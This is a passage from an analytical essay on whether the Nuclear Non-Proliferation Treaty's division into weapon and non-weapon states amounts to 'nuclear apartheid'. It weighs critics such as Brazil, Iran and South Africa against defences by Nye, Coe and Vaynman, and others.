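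Brazil made the charge without having a bomb. In June 1971 João Augusto de Araujo Castro, its ambassador in Washington, gave a speech to Brazil's National War College and published it as an article, *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (Araujo Castro, 1972). He argued that the great powers were using the treaty, like their permanent seats on the Security Council, to freeze the distribution of power at a moment that suited them. He also objected to the assumption that strong states are responsible adults and weak ones are not, since history gives little reason to think that power makes governments prudent.

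This is the most general form of the equality argument, because a state can object to a permanent lower rank without wanting the weapons that go with the higher one. Brazil's motives were more mixed, since its military government wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions. According to the Brazilian scholar Souza, Presidents Lula and Rousseff returned to the idea of frozen power after that government had ended, when they criticised inequalities of power in international bodies between 2003 and 2014. Argentina's ambassador to the UN made a related complaint in 1968, when he called the treaty the "disarmament of the disarmed" (quoted in Egeland, 2017, *The Road to Prohibition*).

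Pakistan's complaint is mainly about India. Hamidi, citing the scholar Runa Das, writes that Pakistan gives nuclear apartheid as its reason for staying outside the treaty but wants recognition as a weapon state. Pakistan's strongest argument is that Singh's case for an Indian deterrent also applies to Pakistan. For years, though, Pakistan offered to join the treaty if India did, which shows that it could have accepted the two classes as long as both countries were non-weapon states.

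Iran used the phrase in a sense much closer to Trivedi's. On 17 September 2005 its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, told the General Assembly that powerful states, by denying treaty members peaceful nuclear technology, "intend to impose a nuclear apartheid". He warned that this would divide the world into "light and dark countries". He also said that Iran's religious principles prohibited the pursuit of nuclear weapons (Ahmadinejad, 2005, *Speech to the United Nations General Assembly*).

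He based his argument on the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV. A country with power plants but no means of making fuel for them depends on foreign suppliers, and suppliers had suspended or cancelled contracts for political reasons. He concluded that the right meant little unless it included enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel. As reassurance, he offered to let foreign companies take part in Iran's enrichment programme.

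The argument about dependence is reasonable, but the same machines that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Parties must also exercise their Article IV right in line with the ban on acquiring weapons. Iran was a poor advocate for the principle because it had concealed enrichment work from the IAEA for years. A week after the speech, the agency's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement.

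South Africa made a similar point without that record. DW's *Iran Makes Nuke Partnership Offer at UN* reports that President Thabo Mbeki, who spoke after Ahmadinejad, did not mention the Iranian proposals and asked for a settlement within the treaty, with the full participation of the IAEA. Two years later the South African ambassador Abdul Minty warned a preparatory meeting for the next review conference against extending the "have or have not" regime to the production of nuclear fuel, and against creating "another kind of cartel" (Minty (2007), *2010 Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Review Conference*). The worry stemmed from President George W. Bush's 2004 proposal that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any country without a full-scale working plant. That would have divided states a second time by what they had already built, this time in a civil industry.

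### No nuclear weapons for anyone

Governments that want abolition object to the hierarchy because the upper class has nuclear weapons, so they think admitting more states to that class would make things worse. The New Agenda Coalition, whose members were Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, all non-weapon states, took this position. In a joint article of May 2005, which Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs republishes, their foreign ministers wrote that the world would be safe only when nobody had nuclear weapons. They criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for slow progress on disarmament, but added that those states' arsenals were "no excuse" for other nations to build their own. They called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the treaty without weapons.

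Equality through abolition avoids the difficulty in Singh's argument because it permits no new arsenals. The argument for abolition has a practical weakness, since its advocates must persuade the states that have nuclear weapons to give them up.

South Africa has unusual standing to make the case. Its apartheid government had built six warheads and was working on a seventh when it decided to dismantle them, as the deputy foreign minister recounts in Botes (2025), *The UN's 80 year struggle with nuclear weapons hypocrisy*. After majority rule in 1994, the new government kept the country in the treaty and campaigned for disarmament. Minty (1995), in *The South African concept on nukes*, described the treaty as a "virtual monopoly" for the weapon states, yet South Africa supported its indefinite extension that year. Minty reconciled these positions in his 2007 speech, saying that South Africa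 had accepted the treaty's "inherently discriminatory nature" when it joined but held that discrimination without end was incompatible with the treaty's obligations.

At the close of the failed 2015 review conference, South Africa's delegate said there was a sense that the treaty had degenerated into minority rule, as in apartheid-era South Africa, according to the United Nations summary *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2015). She was talking about how the conference made decisions. The United States, Britain and Canada had rejected the final draft over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That minority differed from the five weapon states, since it included Canada, a non-weapon state, and excluded Russia and China, which were ready to accept the text.

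South Africa later applied the word to the arsenals themselves. In 2023 it called for "an end to nuclear apartheid" (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *South Africa*). At this year's review conference it argued that states which rely on nuclear weapons cannot credibly tell others to do without them, and that the weapons threaten security "regardless of who possesses them" (South Africa (2026)). The last point distinguishes its position from India's in 1998 and from Pakistan's.

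Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, made the same criticism in the *New York Times* in 2004. He wrote that it was unworkable to treat the pursuit of such weapons as immoral for some countries and reliance on them as acceptable for others. He also proposed placing enrichment and other sensitive civil work under multinational control. Unlike Bush's plan, his proposal would have restricted states that already had the plants as well as those that wanted them.

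Some of the states that wanted abolition eventually wrote a treaty that applies the same prohibition to every party. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted on 7 July 2017, forbids its parties to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. The treaty also refers to that date, but gives no state special rights because of it. States that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 and gave them up before joining must accept verification that the elimination is irreversible, and states that still have them when they join must destroy them on an agreed schedule. The treaty resembles the common obligation Trivedi proposed fifty years earlier, but it covers existing warheads as well as new ones.

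The prohibition treaty came into force in January 2021 and held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, while 46 other countries sent observers. On the opening day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged every remaining state to ratify (allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026)).

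The parties agreed on a declaration, which the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not done since 2010, although agreement is easier among governments that already share a position. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that they promised to challenge the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and to stigmatise possession of nuclear weapons by any state. They set up a voluntary programme to match victims of nuclear use and testing with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

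The conference's president, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, maintained that the treaty already affects nuclear-armed states that refuse to join. As evidence, campaigners cited a new British inquiry about veterans of the country's nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensation for test victims. Even if the treaty helped bring these about, they concern harm from past tests, and neither government has moved towards giving up its warheads.

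### Whether new forums have stabilised the hierarchy

Egeland's Oxford doctoral thesis on disarmament diplomacy from 1968 to 2017 offers an unflattering explanation of why the non-weapon states keep creating institutions like this one. He begins by noting that diplomats hold more and more meetings on nuclear disarmament, yet multilateral negotiations have never led directly to the dismantling of a single warhead. Governments have made all their stockpile cuts on their own or through bilateral agreements.

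Egeland argues that non-weapon states invest in these meetings because they want recognition as sovereign equals. They can tolerate a lower legal rank while they believe it is temporary. When the weapon states seem to have no intention of disarming, that belief weakens and the order goes through what he calls a crisis of legitimacy. Non-weapon states respond by demanding new forums and rules. Once they have them, they can again act as equals and see signs of progress. The crisis then passes, but the five weapon states keep their weapons and status.

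Egeland finds three such waves. In the first, from 1975 to 1978, the non-aligned states obtained a special session of the General Assembly and reforms to the UN's disarmament bodies. The second, in the 1990s, led to the test-ban treaty, a stronger review process for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons from the International Court of Justice. The third ran from 2013 to 2017 and ended with the prohibition treaty. He thinks it may break the pattern because its supporters rejected the division of states into two classes altogether.

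Brazil, long a leading critic of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a good example of the mechanism. It criticised the treaty for three decades, then joined in 1998 and accepted the status it had objected to. One reason it later gave was the strengthened review process that the parties had adopted in 1995 (Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015)). But Brazil also mentioned the end of the Cold War, and the general difficulty with Egeland's argument is that other motives may explain why states supported the treaty. Non-weapon states may have stayed in it mainly because they wanted their neighbours to stay without the bomb, in which case the treaty might have survived without the extra forums.

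Stability is not necessarily a bad result, either. Egeland himself says that these efforts helped uphold the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who regards that spread as the greatest danger could read his account as a success story.

His hope for the prohibition treaty is harder to judge. South Africa asked this year's review conference to recognise it as a "complementary tool" that neither replaces nor diminishes the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its supporters have kept their non-weapon status while opening another forum where they meet without the nuclear powers, which looks like the old pattern. But the new treaty has not restored confidence in the old one, whose review conference failed again in May.

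### Race and empire

The arguments for equal standing and for abolition do not depend on colonial history. Scholars of race and empire also claim that Western governments have used standards inherited from colonial rule to judge which countries can be trusted with nuclear weapons.

In his 1979 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui argued that African states should acquire a nuclear capability as a step toward abolition, because the prospect of bombs in the Third World would alarm the great powers into giving up their own. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since then, but the established powers responded with sanctions, export controls and negotiations, and kept their arsenals. African governments instead set up a zone without nuclear weapons. In an interview published by the Wilson Center (2017), Minty said that they wanted to "seal off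 Africa" from nuclear tests and weapons development.

In a 1999 essay, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*, the American anthropologist Hugh Gusterson discussed four reasons that Western commentators commonly gave for keeping the bomb from Third World countries: they were too poor to afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lacked the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and their governments were too immature to be trusted. Gusterson replied that the established powers had the same faults. The United States also had poor citizens and a record of accidents with its own weapons. He concluded that the commentators were contrasting a rational West with an irrational East, a habit that the critic Edward Said had called orientalism.

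Gusterson's comparison is effective against the claim that Indian bombs are dangerous and American ones are not, but it does not show that new arsenals are safe. If the American record is as bad as he says, that is a reason to worry about every additional state that acquires nuclear weapons.

Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), a history of American policy since the Second World War, calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty "an empty pledge not to sin, enforced by sinners". Maddock argues that officials in Washington assumed some states could be trusted with the bomb and others could not. The resulting order put the United States at the top, its allies and the other major powers next, and the postcolonial states at the bottom. He blames a belief in American exceptionalism and a faith in American technology so strong that officials doubted others could build a bomb unaided.

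This ranking does not match the treaty's two classes. China is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, although Washington feared a Chinese bomb in the 1960s more than almost any other country's. Canada, Sweden, Italy and West Germany joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, as did Nigeria and Indonesia. Racial attitudes may have affected which countries officials suspected and which they protected, but they do not explain the cutoff date, which the drafters could hardly have set much earlier without excluding China.

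The cutoff is more closely connected with empire than with race, because a state qualified by exploding a device and the colonial powers did not always do so at home. France held its first test in 1960 in the desert of Algeria, which it then ruled. That test helped to make France a weapon state, while Algeria, independent since 1962, is a non-weapon state. The delegate of Palau told the 2015 review conference that the Pacific region had suffered more than 300 nuclear test explosions without its "consultation or consent". She linked them to the very high rates of cancer among Pacific islanders. This part of the charge concerns who carried out the tests and who lived near them, so it does not depend on anyone's private prejudices.

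Shampa Biswas, a political scientist, accepts that the nuclear order has a racial side but distrusts the governments that complain about it. Her 2001 article on nuclear apartheid, as Hamidi summarises it, dealt with India's use of the phrase after the 1998 tests. Biswas objected that those who use the phrase claim "democratic entitlements" for states and ignore the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". A government that acquires the bomb on behalf of its people gives a handful of officials the power to kill millions of others, and probably puts its own people at greater risk. In a later book she added that nuclear weapons had done little for the poor in countries such as India and Pakistan.

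Hamidi goes further, concluding that the charge is "not ultimately about justice but about status and legitimacy". That describes Pakistan well and India in 1998 fairly well, but not South Africa, which gave up its weapons and wants everybody else to do so, though it uses the same words.

### Whether "apartheid" is the right word

South African apartheid classified people by race and made their legal rights depend on the result, whereas the treaty's cutoff is on its face a test of what a government had done. But a country that was still a colony in the 1950s had no government of its own that could have started a weapons programme, so for much of Africa and parts of Asia the classification depended on a history they had not chosen.

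The treaty makes moving between classes harder than apartheid law did. Apartheid law had a procedure by which a few hundred people a year changed their official race, but the treaty has none. In practice, though, states have had more freedom than Black South Africans, who could not opt out of apartheid law. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons, but they faced some sanctions and lost some trade.

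Consent is the largest difference in law, because the treaty binds only states that have joined it. Egeland mentions the legal argument that a treaty cannot violate the equality of states that freely agreed to it, though he thinks the division remains open to the charge in practice. Whether consent justifies the two classes depends partly on what the states were offered and what they could refuse. The South African government that accepted non-weapon status in 1991 was chosen by an electorate that excluded the black majority, and the government elected in 1994 chose to keep the commitment.

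Hamidi also found in the Geneva record that several unarmed states were proud of their non-nuclear status, which complicates the view that it was imposed on them. Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", and Poland's delegate said that non-nuclear status should not be considered discriminatory. Poland was a Soviet ally and had reason to defend the superpowers' project, but Brazil and Sweden belonged to neither bloc. Hamidi thinks that by building an identity around the category, such states strengthened the hierarchy they were trying to subvert. Even so, their pride suggests that the label meant more to them than subjection.

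Apartheid also governed almost every part of life, including where people could live, whom they could marry and whether they could vote. The treaty covers one technology, and states of both classes have equal votes in the General Assembly. Critics can answer that the inequalities overlap. The five nuclear-weapon states held more than 97 per cent of the world's warheads in 2016, by Egeland's figures, as well as all the permanent seats on the Security Council. But the treaty did not create those seats. The UN Charter did, and governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test.

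The comparison is therefore loose on scope, race and consent, and fairly close on the permanence of the legal ranks. Many differences of power between states exist without any rule, but governments wrote this one down as a rule and made it permanent, which "apartheid" conveys and "inequality" would not. Hamidi explains that the word also joined two causes that the new states of Asia and Africa already shared. At the Bandung conference of 1955, they had called for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to racial discrimination, including in South Africa.

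The comparison also suggests that the remedy is to end the division between states, which not every user of the phrase wanted. In 1983 the South African government offered separate chambers of parliament to citizens it classed as Coloured and Indian, but went on excluding the black majority. Opponents of apartheid rejected this because it widened the privileged group and kept the system. Anyone who takes the analogy seriously should also oppose recognising a sixth or seventh weapon state. The analogy therefore supports the New Agenda Coalition's position much better than Pakistan's.

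The apartheid analogy is imperfect, because black South Africans gained nothing from their exclusion, whereas a non-weapon state gains something when its neighbours are bound by the same promise. Dividing states into two classes also leaves out those in between, such as Japan and Germany, which rely on American weapons. South Africa told the 2026 conference that such states bear an additional responsibility to show that their military doctrines are compatible with abolition.

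Most of all, using the word "apartheid" this way gives governments a sympathy that belongs to people. If every state has an equal claim to the bomb because it is a state, the apartheid government had that claim in the 1980s, when it was secretly building its six warheads. Few people who now speak of nuclear apartheid would accept that conclusion, and most South Africans had no say in the weapons program.

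## The case for accepting two classes of states

Most defenders of the treaty concede that its two classes of states are unequal. They ask whether people in either class are safer with the treaty than without it.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, made the best-known version of this defence in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, which *Foreign Policy* published in the summer of 1985, shortly before the parties' third review conference. He had helped to run the policy he was defending, as chair of the National Security Council's committee on non-proliferation under President Carter.

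### Nye's conditions

Nye reasoned mainly from consequences. If giving every state the same right to nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely, then the states without them have their own reason to prefer an unequal arrangement. The argument resembles the philosopher John Rawls's test for inequality within a society, which is whether the arrangement benefits its worst-off members.

He thought nuclear inequality was acceptable only under certain conditions. He asked the states that keep the weapons to hold them only for self-defence and to respect the independence of the states that have none. He also asked them to take special care to lower the risk of nuclear use, since outsiders would suffer from it too, and to rely on the weapons less over time.

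Nye's conditions concern how a state behaves, but Article IX defines a weapon state by when it first tested. A weapon state that bullied its neighbours would fail his conditions and keep its legal status. So his argument supports a conditional privilege rather than the unconditional one the treaty grants. His conditions also do not admit a well-behaved newcomer, such as India in 1998, to the upper class. Nye could reply that each new arsenal adds danger however responsible its owner is, while an existing one is hard to remove.

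The war in Ukraine is a hard case for Nye. Ukraine returned its Soviet warheads to Russia under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in exchange for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) wrote that it is too simplistic to think keeping the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe, and that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own.

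That may be good advice. But Russia, a weapon state, had attacked a non-weapon state, and its leaders had hinted at nuclear use to keep other countries from intervening, so at least one of Nye's conditions did not hold for Russia. A government might reasonably conclude that the inequality is unjustified, at least in Russia's case, and that it should stay in the treaty anyway. Much of the quarrel over the treaty comes from confusing whether it is fair with whether it is worth keeping.

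### What the non-weapon states received

Diplomats more often defend the treaty as a bargain. The non-weapon states gave up the bomb in return for help with civil nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament negotiations, and their neighbours' agreement to do the same. Nobody could force them to agree. In *Nuclear Collisions*, Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues begin from the principle that international legal regimes depend on consent, so a state must accept both the limits on its behaviour and the body that audits it.

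Civil technology is the weakest part of the bargain, because states could get it without joining. Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor before the treaty existed. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors and fuel-making technology, 23 years before Brazil joined. Supplier governments later tightened their rules, which made membership worth more, but members still complain about access. Herrera, Kulkarni and Garrido (2023) list obstacles to obtaining nuclear materials and technology for peaceful purposes among the main disputes that Global South countries have with the weapon states and their NATO allies.

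The neighbours' promise not to build the bomb is worth much more to a state than help with reactors. A government that renounces the bomb gives up an option it might never have used, and in exchange every rival in its region that joins gives up the same option and admits inspectors. Nye (2024) reported in *Is nuclear proliferation back* that many observers feared an Iranian bomb would lead Saudi Arabia to seek one quickly. For Saudi Arabia's other neighbours, keeping both countries to their promises matters more than any reactor.

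Non-weapon states make this exchange as equals. Egypt and Indonesia, for example, give the same undertaking they receive, and the five weapon states are not part of it. The value of having neighbours without nuclear weapons therefore does not by itself justify exempting anyone. Argentina and Brazil obtained much of this benefit on their own by setting up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before either had joined the treaty.

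To justify the exemption, a defender needs a further claim about the five nuclear-weapon states. One is that they would never have signed a treaty that disarmed them, so the choice in 1968 was between an unequal treaty and none. This is probably true of complete disarmament, but less clear for the halt in production that India asked for. It also explains why the other states accepted the inequality, but does not show that they were obliged to. The second possible claim is that the treaty needed powerful states to enforce it, which depends on how the spread of nuclear weapons was held back.

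### A world of thirty nuclear powers

The strongest defence of the two classes is that non-weapon states would be worse off without the treaty, even if the five nuclear powers never disarm. If the treaty were gone and thirty governments had the bomb, a non-weapon state would still face the five old arsenals, and it would also have to worry about the new ones or pay for its own.

The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of nuclear powers. Five powers make 10 pairs, nine make 36, and thirty make 435. The danger would not grow in the same proportion, because most of those pairs would have no quarrel. But many would share a border, and every arsenal brings a risk of accident, theft or a false alarm.

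On this reasoning, a broken promise under Article VI is a poor reason to abandon the treaty. A government that leaves in protest eliminates no warheads, and its neighbours may feel free to arm, the same risk it would have run by letting the treaty lapse in 1995. The weapon states know this, so critics suspect them of relying on it.

The argument depends on the premise that more nuclear states mean more danger. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, rejected this premise. He thought more might be better, because such destructive weapons make governments cautious. If he was right, the treaty has no good defence, and the apartheid charge becomes stronger, since the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would be withholding weapons that would make other people safer.

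The evidence is against relying on Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons make states cautious. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, discusses Mark Bell's work on how states behave once they have the bomb. Bell found that the bomb can enable anything from compromise to aggression. Caution is one likely result, but relying on it would require thirty governments to be cautious in every crisis.

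States do not all face the same choice, however. A government that would rather have no nuclear weapons in its region than be the only one with them will gladly renounce them as long as it can be sure that others have too, and a treaty with inspectors gives it most of what it needs. A government that would rather be the only one with the bomb will be tempted to let its neighbours sign and then build in secret. If it is willing to be caught, inspection alone will not stop it, and someone has to threaten penalties severe enough to deter it.

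### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

The defence also depends on the claim that the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) called it "the central barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons". People who believe this usually start from President John F. Kennedy's news conference of 21 March 1963, when he said he saw the possibility that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today. *Nonproliferation After North Korea* (Nye 2006), written after that country's first test, used Kennedy's forecast to argue that governments were slowing the spread better than might be expected.

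Kennedy was talking about the 1970s, so his warning should be compared with the number of nuclear states at the end of that decade. By then six states had exploded a device, and most analysts credited Israel with warheads as well. That total is less than half of his lowest number. The gap exists on either date, but it shows only that something held the spread back. Kennedy was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent, so his numbers are a poor estimate of what would have happened without a treaty.

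A sceptic could instead count only the states that armed themselves after the treaty took effect in 1970. That excludes China, which tested in 1964, and Israel, which probably had the bomb before the treaty took effect. An article in American Affairs points out that at least three of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and North Korea, armed themselves after 1970. Three in more than half a century is still few when, according to *Durable institution under fire*, over 30 states have at some point explored the nuclear option. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later gave up its warheads, while at least twenty stopped before doing so.

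The record looks better still among the non-weapon states that joined. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes in its review of the arguments, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first nuclear test.

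Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. In 1991 investigators found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. The war over Kuwait, fought for other reasons, ended the programme.

The agency then began to check whether states had declared all their nuclear material, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gave it wider access. It still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspections help to slow a determined cheat and to warn other governments, which then decide how to respond.

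Pessimists accept most of this but say that it confuses cause with effect. They argue that states that never wanted the bomb had no reason to refuse the treaty, and that states that did want it, such as India, stayed out. If so, the treaty sorted states without changing their behavior. Every newly armed state since 1970 was outside the treaty when it first tested, but this would be expected whether the pessimists are right or the treaty worked.

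### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, two American political scientists, tried to separate these possibilities in their 2016 paper *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* A companion CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains the problem they faced and their approach. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had found less proliferation among members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

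Each observation is one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1980. Comparing all members with all non-members would mislead, because the members include states like Ireland and the non-members include states like Pakistan. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used each country's measurable traits in each year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired country-years of members and non-members that were similar on these measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

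They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. Their sensitivity checks suggested that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse the direction of this effect.

Matching can balance only what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that does not, and if such governments tended to stay out, the treaty will seem more effective than it was. Governments that joined to hide their weapons ambitions, as some accuse Iraq of doing, bias the estimate the other way. Governments also change their minds. The Shah's Iran joined in 1970, and the Islamic Republic inherited an obligation it had not chosen and would have found awkward to renounce in public. Its limited restraint is an effect of the treaty that no measure of the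 Shah's preferences would predict.

Comparing members with non-members is also difficult because nearly every country has joined. The comparison depends heavily on a few holdouts, including India, Pakistan, Israel and, for some years, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. With so few cases, historians' disputes about when a secret programme began or ended can change a result. CSIS doubts that statistics will ever settle the question, since nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

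The method could also understate the benefit. If a state gives up the bomb because its neighbours have joined, the treaty has affected it whether or not it signed, and comparing members with non-members would miss this. On balance, it is reasonable to believe that the treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but how much is far less certain. The estimate covers only the effect of joining on states without the bomb, and does not test whether they would have behaved differently under a treaty that also bound the five nuclear-weapon states to stop production.

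### Superpower collusion

In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, also political scientists, used a game-theoretic model to explain how an unequal treaty could work without being especially generous. Their article combines two views that scholars had usually treated as rivals. One is that the treaty is the bargain described above, and the other is that it is a cartel, in which the states that have a product agree to keep everyone else out of the market.

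In the model, the superpowers can force a state to give up its nuclear ambitions, but doing so takes so much effort that it would not be worthwhile if most states wanted the bomb. Most states would rather everyone held back than live in a world full of nuclear states, so the superpowers need to coerce only a few. That coercion also makes it safer for the willing states to comply, since they can expect the superpowers to stop a neighbour who cheats.

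The United States and the Soviet Union also had to act together. If only one of them restrained its allies, the other could gain by arming its own or by offering a restrained ally protection and help. In a passage that Maddux and Macdonald reproduce, Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted "at the expense of certain states".

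Coe and Vaynman argue that the two superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Then France became a difficult ally in NATO, China quarrelled with Moscow, and both superpowers decided that nuclear-armed allies brought more problems than benefits. The model's predictions also fit data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

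The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks this gives France and China too much importance. In his view, Moscow cared above all about West Germany, and the United States changed its policy when Soviet missiles could reach it. He draws on research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had described the treaty as "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union did not criticise India when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

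American enforcement was uneven too. Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, and when it failed, it asked them not to test or declare their weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of the objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

This record weakens the account of the treaty as a bargain more than the claim that the treaty worked. Enforcers who act only when it suits them can still keep the number of nuclear states low. But a non-weapon state in South Asia could not count on protection from nuclear-armed neighbours, which was supposed to be its main reward for joining. Bangladesh and Sri Lanka both joined in 1979 and now share a region with India and Pakistan, two nuclear powers that never joined.

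*Durable institution under fire* suggests that the treaty may also owe some of its success to the Cold War, when two powers could settle matters between them. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, argues that the powers still have good reason to cooperate but have little time to reverse the slide towards a new nuclear arms race. If enforcement needs their cooperation and they no longer provide it, the willing states lose some of the assurance that made compliance safe.

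### Protection as the rival explanation

Many historians would give American alliances more credit than the treaty for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that trusts the United States to defend it has less need for a bomb, and a state that depends on American troops and trade has reason to listen when Washington objects to its building one. The historian Francis Gavin goes further, arguing that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy, as containing communism was, and that the treaty was one of several tools for achieving it.

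Bell et al. (2023) summarise research that credits American policy with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan out of their nuclear programmes. Hal Brands, another reviewer, wonders how much of the effect on front-line states like South Korea came from the promise of protection rather than from the American soldiers stationed there. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic assurance*, is more sceptical about alliances in general, and finds that keeping an ally from starting a programme is easier than stopping one already under way.

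Britain and France don't fit the theory well, since both were American allies when they built the bomb. Alliances also can't explain why Indonesia, Egypt or Nigeria didn't build one. Some of these countries lacked the means, but CSIS notes that dozens of states now have the money and skill to build a weapon. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, instead explains the spread of weapons largely by the actions of suppliers, buyers and the powers that block them, and argues that it speeds up when suppliers compete.

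These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes admit. The treaty gave American officials a rule to cite, inspectors gave them information, and alliances gave them influence. CSIS adds that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when the United States no longer had a Soviet partner to collude with. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, see the same period as evidence of American power. They argue that a government that refused the treaty could play the two superpowers against each other during the Cold War, but not after 1991.

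The alliance explanation provides a defence of unequal arsenals that the bargain account does not. If Japan and West Germany stayed unarmed because American weapons protected them, then American disarmament in 1970 might have led both to build nuclear weapons. This argument supports an American arsenal large enough to reassure allies, but it does little to justify the Chinese or French arsenals, and it gives states without a nuclear protector no reason to accept the inequality.

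### Consent and permanence

Pressure on the signatories weakens the claim that they consented. Both superpowers bribed or threatened some of their clients into signing. South Korea depended on American troops to deter an attack from the North, so it could not easily ignore an American objection to its weapons programme. Such an agreement is legally binding, but it is weak evidence that the state thought the terms fair.

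This objection does not apply to every signatory. If Coe and Vaynman are right, most states complied willingly and the superpowers coerced only a few. The best-documented targets, such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, were mostly prosperous or well-protected allies, not the African and Asian states on whose behalf critics usually speak of apartheid. Those states had a different problem, which was that others had written most of the terms they were offered.

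The 1995 extension is more troubling, because it made the terms permanent. Craig and colleagues describe how the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of states to secure it. A defender could say that restraint is worth more when it has no end date, since a government that expects the rule to lapse in ten years has a reason to start preparing now. That is a fair objection to a fixed expiry, but a weaker one to the renewable terms the parties could have chosen instead.

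The treaty's history suggests that it did not have to be permanent to provide its benefits. For its first 25 years nobody knew whether it would continue, and most of the states that had worried Kennedy's generation joined anyway. Making it permanent also adds less certainty than it seems to, because any party can still leave on three months' notice.

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international order, questioned the treaty on the eve of its first review conference, a year after India's nuclear test. In *Rethinking Non-Proliferation*, Bull (1975) noted growing scepticism about the treaty and the wider effort to control the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not think a general spread would be safe, but he doubted whose order the treaty preserved, since superpower arms control reduced the risk of war in a way that also protected the existing distribution of power.

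Defenders can accept that description. Everyone shared the superpowers' interest in avoiding nuclear war, and a rule may serve both strong and weak states. But defenders must then explain to the weak states why the strong should keep so much of the gain. Nye answered that the weapon states must meet certain conditions, and the treaty addresses the question in Article VI.

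## What Article VI obliges the weapon states to do

Article VI is a single sentence that binds "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", so Nigeria and Ireland owe the same duty as the United States. They must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament". That last phrase was common in the diplomacy of the 1960s and meant abolishing weapons of mass destruction and cutting conventional forces.

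Article VI sets no date for nuclear disarmament or for general disarmament. Its only reference to time, "at an early date", follows the mention of the arms race. The parties must negotiate on "effective measures" relating to the arms race and nuclear disarmament, and the article calls for a treaty only on general disarmament.

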